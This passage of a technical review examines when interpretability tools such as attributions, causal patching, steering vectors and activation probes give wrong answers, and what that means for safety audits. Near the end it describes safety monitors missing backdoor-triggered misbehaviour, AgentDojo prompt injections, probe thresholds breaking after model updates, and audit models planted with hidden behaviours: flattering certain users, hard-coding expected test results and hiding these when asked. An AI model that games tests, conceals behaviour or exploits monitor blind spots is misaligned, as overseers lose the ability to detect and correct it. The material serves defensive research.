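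The theorem extends this to models with many features. It concerns a user who wants to tell which of two behaviours, A or B, a model shows when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. It makes four assumptions:

- The scores are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range under study.
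- The possible models include all those that show A or B within that range and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough if A and B are themselves made of linear pieces.
- The user relies only on the scores for this one input.

Let specificity be the lowest probability of correctly recognising A, over all the models that show it, and sensitivity the same for B. Then

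specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models on which these methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the attribution scores could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

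*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) similarly found in user tests that attribution maps helped people identify biases in simple cases but not in complex ones.

The theorem is about how little the scores reveal about a model's behaviour. It does not prove that attribution methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it for that. Several kinds of forecast remain possible because they use more than the scores. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The three models above have gradients of 1, 0 and −1, so the gradient distinguishes them.

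For larger changes, the analyst can rerun the model with random values of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a suitable test with n runs never raises a false alarm and detects an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. The number grows quickly when several features change together, and their example with ten features needs about 20,000 runs.

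The theorem also leaves room for a forecast, fitted to one trained model's gradients and activations, of where the scores predict the wrong direction.

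## Causal claims: finding the inputs on which they hold

A causal account of a network describes the intermediate steps that lead to an answer and where in the network each step happens. For example, an account of how a model adds three numbers might be that it first adds two of them, and that a particular activation in layer 10 carries the subtotal. Such an account can be correct for some inputs but not others.

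### Swapping values between two inputs

An interchange intervention tests the account. Suppose the base input is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source input is 4 + 5 + 6. The analyst takes the activation that supposedly carries the subtotal in the source run and patches it into the base run. If the account is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the account for this pair.

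*PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such pairs for which the network's output matches the account's prediction. A score near 100% supports the account. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that intermediate scores are harder to interpret because they don't show where the failures are.

Two accounts can both score about 50% but differ in where they are reliable. Suppose the first is reliable within a fixed 70% of the inputs. Every swap between two of those inputs works and every other swap fails, so it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Suppose the second fails on about half of each input's swaps, with no pattern, so it isn't reliable on any input.

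The score also describes pairs of inputs, so it isn't the chance that the account holds for a single input. The same input may swap successfully with one input but not with another.

### From pairs to a forecast

Li and colleagues use the pattern of successful swaps to divide the inputs into groups. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly. Otherwise, a failed swap might reflect the model's own mistake instead of a fault in the account.
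2. Align a variable in the account with a site in the network. The analyst can patch whole activations, or use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation so that swapping only a few of the rotated coordinates produces the predicted answers.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and join the two if both results match the prediction. Then extract a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined.
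4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, using either simple facts about the input or the network's internal features.

The 98% threshold stops a few failed pairs from breaking up a group. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, up to 99 of which can fail. Finding the largest group is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most connections and keeps adding whichever input leaves the highest share of pairs connected. They keep the largest group found and can repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

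The third step takes a lot of computation. One experiment used 512 prompts, which form 130,816 pairs and require twice as many patched runs. The classifier avoids this computation for new inputs because it needs only the input's own features. It can therefore predict where the causal account will fail, but only for inputs that the model answers correctly.

### A logic task with a known structure

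Li and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they could work out the right account. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the expression

(o1 and o2) or o3

Each of the three variables is a true-or-false comparison between symbols in the prompt. For example, o3 is true when the second and fourth symbols match. The trained model was right 99.7% of the time.

They began with a deliberately crude account whose only variable was the final answer. Alignment search found a site in layer 7, before the final position, that seemed to carry this answer with an accuracy of about 0.78. A site with no influence on the output would score about 0.53, because two random inputs often have the same answer.

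The result makes sense if the site carries only o3. After a swap, the network then combines the source's o3 with the base's own "o1 and o2". If the source's o3 is true, the predicted and actual answers are both true. If it is false, there are four cases:

| "o1 and o2" in the base | "o1 and o2" in the source | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False |
| True | True | True | True |
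| True | False | False | True |
| False | True | True | False |

When each variable is independently true half the time, a site that carries only o3 scores 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

The method found this structure without being given it. On most inputs in the dense group, "o1 and o2" is false, so the full answer equals o3 and a site that carries o3 appears to carry the answer. On most of the remaining inputs, "o1 and o2" is true. Swaps within that group also match the prediction, but only because the answer is true whatever the value of o3. The failures occur when the analyst swaps between the groups.

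Classifiers trained on the truth values and classifiers trained on SAE latents both predicted well which group a new input belonged to. Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the account as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found a site for o1 in layer 5.

The resulting account also distinguishes between two ways of computing the answer. The expression (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) gives the same answer as the original on every input, so accuracy can't show which expression the model uses, but the swaps favoured the original.

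### Retrieving a name from a list

Each prompt in the second task had ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right sentence by its position in the list.

To test this, Li and colleagues patched the whole activation at the last token in layer 15 from a source prompt into a base prompt. Suppose the question in the source prompt is about its second sentence and the question in the base prompt is about its ninth. If the activation encodes the position, the patched model should output the name of the person in the base prompt's second sentence.

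Only 24% of pairs swapped successfully in both directions. The dense group was mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one, and questions about the fourth to ninth sentences mostly fell outside it. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found, by examining positions one at a time, that the account fails in the middle of the list, so this experiment shows the method can recover a known failure region.

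Li and colleagues compared two classifiers for new prompts. The simpler one used only the position of the sentence in question. Among the prompts it selected, 90% of swaps matched the account, and 81% of pairs matched in both directions. For the other classifier, which used SAE latents, the figures were 98% and 97%.

These percentages measure how well the account holds on the selected prompts, not how often the classifier puts a prompt in the right group. A full comparison also needs each classifier's coverage, since one that selects fewer prompts can more easily avoid failures. Still, the result suggests that the activations contain information about the account's reliability that the sentence's position doesn't provide.

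### Languages and cities

In the third task, Llama-3.1-8B completed prompts about cities, such as "People in Paris speak". Li and colleagues looked for a part of the activation that carries the city's language, using a version of alignment search meant to change the language without changing other facts, such as the continent or time zone.

Only 14.3% of swaps on held-out pairs gave the predicted language. But the method found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%. Swaps between languages generally failed. A classifier using SAE latents put new cities in the right group 90% of the time.

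The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. If both cities are English-speaking, the account predicts that the answer will still be English after the swap. A site that had no influence on the answer would pass this test every time. Its overall score would be the share of pairs with the same language, which could easily be low.

Li and colleagues conclude that the site separates a few large language groups but doesn't carry language in general. The within-language scores don't establish even that much influence. A useful control would score only the pairs for which the account predicts a changed answer. Many pairs in the list task qualify because their two questions are about different positions, but no within-language pairs do.

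In all three tasks, Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, usually a random 20% held out from training. The results therefore don't show whether a classifier would recognise failures in differently worded prompts. The method also needs a proposed account to start from, and most of the accounts they tested had only one variable. If several variables interact, their errors may accumulate and leave no large group of inputs on which swaps work.

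### Steering as a test of a direction

Steering tests a causal claim about a direction in activation space. The analyst adds the direction to the model's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes as expected:

a → a + λs

Here s is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. If s is supposed to represent honesty but adding it makes an honest answer less likely, the claim fails on that input, at least at that strength.

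Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as willingness to accept changes to the model's goals. For each behaviour, they averaged the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations with an answer that shows the behaviour and with one that doesn't. They added the resulting vector at layer 13 and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour.

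Across seven ways of writing the training prompts, the model's preference shifted in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of test questions. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A shift in the wrong direction didn't always change the answer, because the model's original preference could be strong enough to outweigh it.

The average effect was positive for all seven prompt types, so it did not reveal these failures. For example, if steering raises the preference by 2 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other third, the average effect is still +1. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a related summary, the slope of the average preference as λ increases. This slope can also be positive when steering fails on many individual inputs.

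If the output depended linearly on the activation, adding the same vector would have the same effect on every input. The different effects must therefore come from nonlinear processing later in the network. The gradient estimate from attribution patching, λ∇M · s, could forecast the effect on a single input, but for a multiple-choice question one steered run measures the actual effect with less computation. Forecasts are more useful when the model writes long answers that someone has to judge.

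### Which behaviours can be steered

The geometry of the training activations predicts fairly well which behaviours are hard to steer. One predictor is how closely each training example's activation difference agrees in direction with the average difference. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), and the cosines are only 0.32. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way.

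Another predictor is how well the two kinds of training activation separate along the steering direction. Like the d used earlier for probe scores, the discriminability index, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within a group. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, 16% of activations lie closer to the other group's average when d′ is 2, and 0.6% do when d′ is 5.

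Braun (2025) extends this work in a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Both predictors fit this explanation, but they describe a whole dataset and don't identify the questions on which steering will fail.

The index can also help an analyst choose where to steer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested five behaviours on three models. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97% of the improvement from the best of 22 layers. This took 15 steered runs for each behaviour and model, instead of 110.

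*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor, based on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation directly to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa measured how often the top token at each layer was correct. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on five models.

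Part of this correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with scores above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 and 0.52 on two models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three. There were also clear exceptions. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score for odd and even numbers was 0.27, but steering changed the target's probability by less than 0.01. The steering direction favoured thousands of other tokens over "odd".

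Billa's results also show that a good probe doesn't guarantee good steering. Probes identified the target answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering in the early layers by adding the corresponding direction did not change the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that geometry also helps predict which SAE latents can steer a model, but this prediction is again about directions rather than individual inputs.

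### Which prompts will fail

Billa also examined individual prompts on which steering failed to make the target the model's top prediction. Clustering them by five measurements at the layer with the best logit-lens score gave four types of failure. The ranges cover three families of task:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative component along the steering direction |
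| Looks like a success | 10–35% | All five measurements resemble those of successful prompts |
| Unstable | 10–27% | Small random changes to the activation have a large effect on the output |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Small changes have little effect, and the component along the steering direction is low |

These describe known failures, so they don't show how many successful prompts would trigger the same warnings. A negative component may be common among successes too, because the steering vector points from the average activation for other answers towards the average for the target answer, and Billa steered only prompts with other answers. A forecast based on these five measurements also couldn't reliably find the failures that look like successes.

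Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some of the uncertainty about single inputs is unavoidable. Adding a request for the target concept to a prompt changes the input's activation. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same change.

For example, suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone. If the first concept is the target, it is present only in the first case, but the difference is the same in both. Gao and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the difference and the steering vector don't always determine how an input will respond.

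They also tested whether inputs with similar differences respond similarly to steering. For each input, they recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in Gemma-2B-IT's output. Across pairs of inputs, the correlation between the similarity of their differences and the gap between their strengths was −0.034, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence against using overall similarity to predict responses to steering, though a few directions within the differences could still be informative.

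The proof doesn't rule out forecasts that use other information, such as how the model reacts once steering begins. Hundia and colleagues tested a simple check of this kind. After the steered model answered, they ran the same text through the unsteered model and measured where the answer's activation lay along the steering direction. If it was closer to the average for answers that show the behaviour, they predicted that steering had succeeded.

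On multiple-choice questions, the check worked almost perfectly for three behaviours, with Matthews correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). For sycophancy and survival instinct, the correlations were only −0.07 to 0.30. The training activations also separated much less clearly for these two behaviours, with a d′ of about 1.7 to 2.5, compared with 5 to 10 for the others. Even where it worked, the check needed the finished answer, and its results on longer answers were inconsistent.

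Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, made predictions much earlier. They collected 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as successful, under-steered (the concept was missing) or over-steered (the answer was no longer coherent).

The forecast compared the activations from the first six tokens of a steered answer with those from an unsteered run on the same tokens, measuring how far and in which direction steering had moved them. For steering vectors based on average differences, the F1 score averaged over the three outcomes was about 0.8 on concepts seen in training and 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of training. Steering strength was also an input and probably accounts for some of this performance, since low strengths tend to under-steer and high strengths to over-steer.

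The forecast correctly classified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steered. It was still useful for choosing a strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues used it to rank the possible strengths, then generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, and generated about 11% as many tokens.

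## Where failure forecasts themselves break down

A forecast that works on held-out data can still mislead. The reference measurement may be wrong on both the training and test inputs, or the model may change after the analyst fits the forecast. Forecasts are also limited from the start because an activation lacks some of the information in the text, and its exact values depend on how the computer rounds numbers.

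### Information missing from the activation

The text determines the activation, and the activation determines the tool's output. Each step can lose information but can't add any. A forecast based on the activation can therefore use information that the tool didn't use, but not information already lost in the network.

Suppose an activation records whether a request contains an alarming word and whether it asks for instructions, but not whether it names a real target. A probe flags every request with an alarming word. If only the flagged requests that ask for instructions are harmful, the probe's errors are the flagged requests that don't ask for them. A forecast can identify all of these errors from the activation, because it records both features.

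Now suppose the harmful requests are the alarming ones that name a real target, and half of the alarming requests do. Someone who reads the text can identify every error, but the best forecast from this activation gives every alarming request a 50% risk of error. If half of all requests contain an alarming word, the forecast's AUROC is still 0.83, although it does no better than chance among the alarming requests.

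Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the limit formally. Let O be everything an observer can see at the time of the forecast, Y the outcome to predict, and A the activation that a frozen model computes from O. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once O is known, A adds no information about Y, so an ideal forecaster with O never does worse than one with only A.

Real forecasters are not ideal, so activations can still help. The model's weights reflect a huge amount of training text, while a small text classifier may learn from only a few thousand examples. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. A classifier that used only the words detected 38% of the high-stakes requests, and adding activations raised this to 64%.

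How much activations improve a text-based forecast depends on how good that forecast already is. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters malicious instructions in a tool's output, Gao's text-based forecast included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The forecast's AUROC during development was 0.902. Adding activations lowered it to 0.888, though the interval for the difference included zero.

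The limit also assumes that O contains everything the model read. If a hidden system prompt affects the activation, the activation can contain information that the visible text lacks.

If a forecaster assigns similar risks to a group of inputs with both correct and incorrect verdicts, and more training examples don't help, the activation it uses may lack the information needed to tell them apart. An analyst can test this by also giving the forecaster the text or an activation from another layer. If either one lets it separate the correct verdicts from the incorrect ones, the original activation lacked the information or held it in a form the forecaster couldn't use.

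Some internal states may leave no signal that a probe can learn. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and a pseudorandom function determines when a model misbehaves, no algorithm with realistic computing time can predict those cases from inputs noticeably better than guessing. The extension of this proof to activations is less convincing, because a model that acts on such a function has to compute its result, which might then be readable from the activations. It is also unknown whether the triggers for misbehaviour in real models are ever that complex.

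### A reference measurement that is wrong

A forecast of attribution-patching error predicts how far an estimate will be from the result of activation patching. If that result is itself misleading, an accurate forecast of low error will make a misleading estimate look reliable.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when an analyst patches one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

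a_patched = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second is always zero.

Suppose the analyst patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, so it only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

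The network is linear, so the gradient estimate of this patch is exact. A forecast of attribution-patching error would correctly predict zero error, even though the estimate and the patch itself both indicate an effect through a pathway that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. They used alignment search to learn directions that carry the order of the two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

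| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 47% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 128% | 63.1% |

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP activation have no effect on that output, so a search of the activation can easily find disconnected directions.

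The results suggest two warning signs. Patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component, and most of that effect disappears when the analyst removes the part of the direction that can't influence the output. The residual-stream direction does not show the second sign.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the second check can also reject good explanations. When they apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which does carry the signal, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8.

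That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Restoring it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but the same happens with the misleading direction. Neither version of the check singles out the misleading direction, so the objection holds, at least in this example.

Wu and colleagues also regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of these prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently accounts for about half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The two papers disagree mainly about whether to call the effect an illusion, and neither gives a reason to assume that a successful patch used the model's usual pathway.

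Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether alignment search would use them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary behaviour. On a task about gender, when some of these pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of alignment search's successes relied mainly on planted pathways. This is strong evidence that the search will use such pathways where they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models. The classifiers that predict where a causal account holds depend on the same kind of search, so they could instead learn to predict where a hidden pathway works.

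Liu also describes a check that needs no labels. The analyst restricts later units to the values they take in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. A large drop suggests that the patch worked through an unusual route.

A simpler check is to measure how far the patched activation is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score another model's answers), computes the Mahalanobis distance and by default flags distances above 2. The cut-off needs care because typical distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, reaching about 64 for Gaussian activations with 4,096 dimensions. It is safer to base the cut-off on the distances of normal activations held out from fitting the mean and covariance.

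An unusual activation can be harmless. For example, a patch can move an activation a long way in a direction that later layers ignore. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from those that activate hidden pathways. *reward-lens* therefore treats a flagged patch as harmful only if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. This rule could also reject a real effect at an unusual activation, so a flag is a reason to run another test.

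Even without hidden pathways, patching results depend on the analyst's choice of altered prompt, component and output measure, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A forecast fitted to one set of choices predicts errors only relative to those choices.

### Updates to the model

A probe's threshold can stop working after a model update even if the probe still ranks inputs well. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15%. AUROC doesn't change, because the ranking stays the same.

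In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such changes across 16 public model updates. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes unchanged to the updated models. The table shows four of their results.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
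|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly larger because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 splits of the benign prompts. In the third row, the probe flagged far too few prompts and missed most of the harmful ones.

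Shire and Kim ran two groups of nine comparisons. The first group mostly covered the step from a base model to an instruction-following one, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons. The second group mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

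An earlier study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), found that further training often made frozen probes unreliable, while quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, mostly did not. It also found that information available before deployment could predict which probes would degrade, so an analyst could recheck those first. However, its criteria for failure use AUROC, and none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons met them.

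Shire and Kim propose a check that uses the benign prompts from which the analyst originally set the threshold T. The analyst runs them through the updated model and compares the new average and standard deviation of their scores (μ₁ and σ₁) with the old ones (μ₀ and σ₀). The estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. In the example with a shift of 1.3, G is about 15. The check raises a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

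Shire and Kim tested it on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer from the first group:

| Check | Damaged thresholds it flagged | Undamaged thresholds it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

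The direct count did about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. Both are measured after an update, so they don't predict which future updates will cause trouble.

Resetting the threshold on the stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group, but it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection, because a few harmful prompts mislabelled as benign can raise the new threshold far too high.

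Shire and Kim tested guardrail probes, but a failure forecast that reads activations and applies a threshold has the same weakness. An update that lowers all the forecast's risk scores will increase coverage even if the tool hasn't improved. An analyst can detect this by checking coverage on stored inputs, but needs new reference measurements to find out whether the tool's error rate has changed.

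A threshold can also fail when neither the model nor the probe has changed. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a threshold meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on new tasks. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.2% of the time. Another probe in the test had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 successful attacks when its threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5%.

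### Proxies that rank datasets wrongly

When labels are missing, an analyst may try to predict performance on new data from a general measure, such as how well a model predicts its training text. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case in which a better score on such a measure goes with worse performance on new data.

Li trained small language models on two artificial datasets, A and B. Each sequence had a long background section and six final tokens. Some sequences were informative, meaning that a label showed whether two of the final tokens belonged to the same group. Dataset A had a highly repetitive background and 10% informative sequences, while dataset B had a less regular background and 95% informative sequences.

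The proxy was essentially the model's lowest loss on held-out sequences from its own dataset. Li then trained a probe on each model to predict the label and tested each probe on sequences with a changed background.

| Run | Dataset the proxy favoured | B's lead in probe accuracy | B's lead on informative sequences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | A | 24.9 points | 26.9 points |
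| 3 | A | 47.4 points | 48.4 points |

The proxy favoured A in every run because the repetitive background was easy to predict. The probe needed the relationship between two tokens near the end, which A rarely contained.

B was still ahead when Li trained and tested the probes on informative sequences alone (last column), although its lead in the first run was tiny. This comparison matters because labels were random in the uninformative sequences, which made up most of A, so no probe could have predicted those labels.

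Li also gave the two datasets the same share of informative sequences but kept the difference in background. The proxy still strongly favoured A, but the average gap in probe accuracy fell to 0.6 points. The proxy was therefore measuring something that hardly mattered for the task.

The experiment used one small architecture, three runs and data designed to separate the proxy from the task. It shows that a good proxy score doesn't guarantee good performance, but it gives little evidence about how often proxies fail on real text. The same problem could affect a failure forecast based on a model's loss or an SAE's average reconstruction error. A dataset may score well on such a measure because much of it is boilerplate, even though the few words that determine a probe's output are unfamiliar.

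A small labelled sample from each of several datasets is enough for a basic check of the proxy. If the proxy ranks the datasets differently from the measured error rates, the analyst shouldn't use it to choose between new datasets.

### Verdicts that change between runs

The same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same activation. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order can change with the batch size (the number of prompts a processor handles together). For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

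In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the same inputs through three open models with different batch sizes and numerical precisions, then counted how often the classifications from probes for film-review sentiment and spam changed.

| Where the probe read the activation | All verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
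| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The last two columns divide the inputs by whether the two runs chose the same token at all four recorded positions. In both groups, the two runs had identical text up to the end of the prompt. Rounding alone rarely changed a verdict. Generation had a larger effect because a tiny difference could change which token the model chose. The runs then continued with different text, so the probe received different inputs.

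These changes limit how well an analyst can use one run to forecast a probe's errors in another. When a probe has only two possible verdicts, every change turns a correct verdict into a wrong one or the reverse. At the 20th generated token, even a perfect record of the probe's errors in one run would therefore be wrong about 2.76% of its verdicts in the other. An analyst can learn that verdicts near the threshold are unstable, but can't predict the direction of a rounding error from the text.

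Average accuracy hides most of these changes in verdicts. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. To measure the noise level, an analyst should run the same inputs twice under realistic conditions and compare the verdicts one by one.

The size of the floor depends on the computing setup. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of Khatri's 201,960 comparisons produced a different verdict. Software whose results don't depend on batch size can also prevent this variation. For generated text, another option is to save the text and rerun it through the model in a fixed setup before applying the probe.

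Khatri's tasks were fairly easy, and the largest batch contained only 16 inputs. Probes for rare or ambiguous harms probably have more inputs near their thresholds, so their verdicts may change more often.

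## What a failure forecast lets an audit claim

The limits of failure forecasts matter most when people use an interpretability tool to help decide whether a model is safe. In an alignment audit, auditors search for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. They can often confirm a behaviour they find by getting the model to misbehave openly, so a tool that is frequently wrong can still supply useful leads. But if they find nothing, their conclusion depends on how often their tools would have missed such a behaviour.

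### Audits of models with planted behaviours

One way to estimate how often an audit misses a behaviour is to run the audit on models with a known behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models for *AuditBench* by further training Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating other users normally. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. Many then confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. Some were trained only to imitate evasive answers, while others were also penalised for confessing.

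The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all the models.

| Tools available to the agent | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
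| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model's replies must begin with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools needed no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. Among models given the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents but hardly changed it on those trained on conversations. On models given the stricter training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

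A failure forecast covers the tool's errors, but an audit's miss rate also includes mistakes by whoever interprets the output. An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct readout. One model wrote code that simply returned the expected test results. Its SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. With another model, latents about AI regulation helped the agent find a bias against regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

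Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The benchmark can't supply a false-alarm rate, because the agent always makes ten guesses, so suppose that an audit never raises a false alarm and that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour. If the audit detects 51.3% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 5%. If it detects 22.2%, the probability falls only to about 8%. An auditor rarely knows which detection rate applies to a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than misbehaviour that develops more diffusely, so the real rate could be lower still.

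### Internal evidence in a safety report

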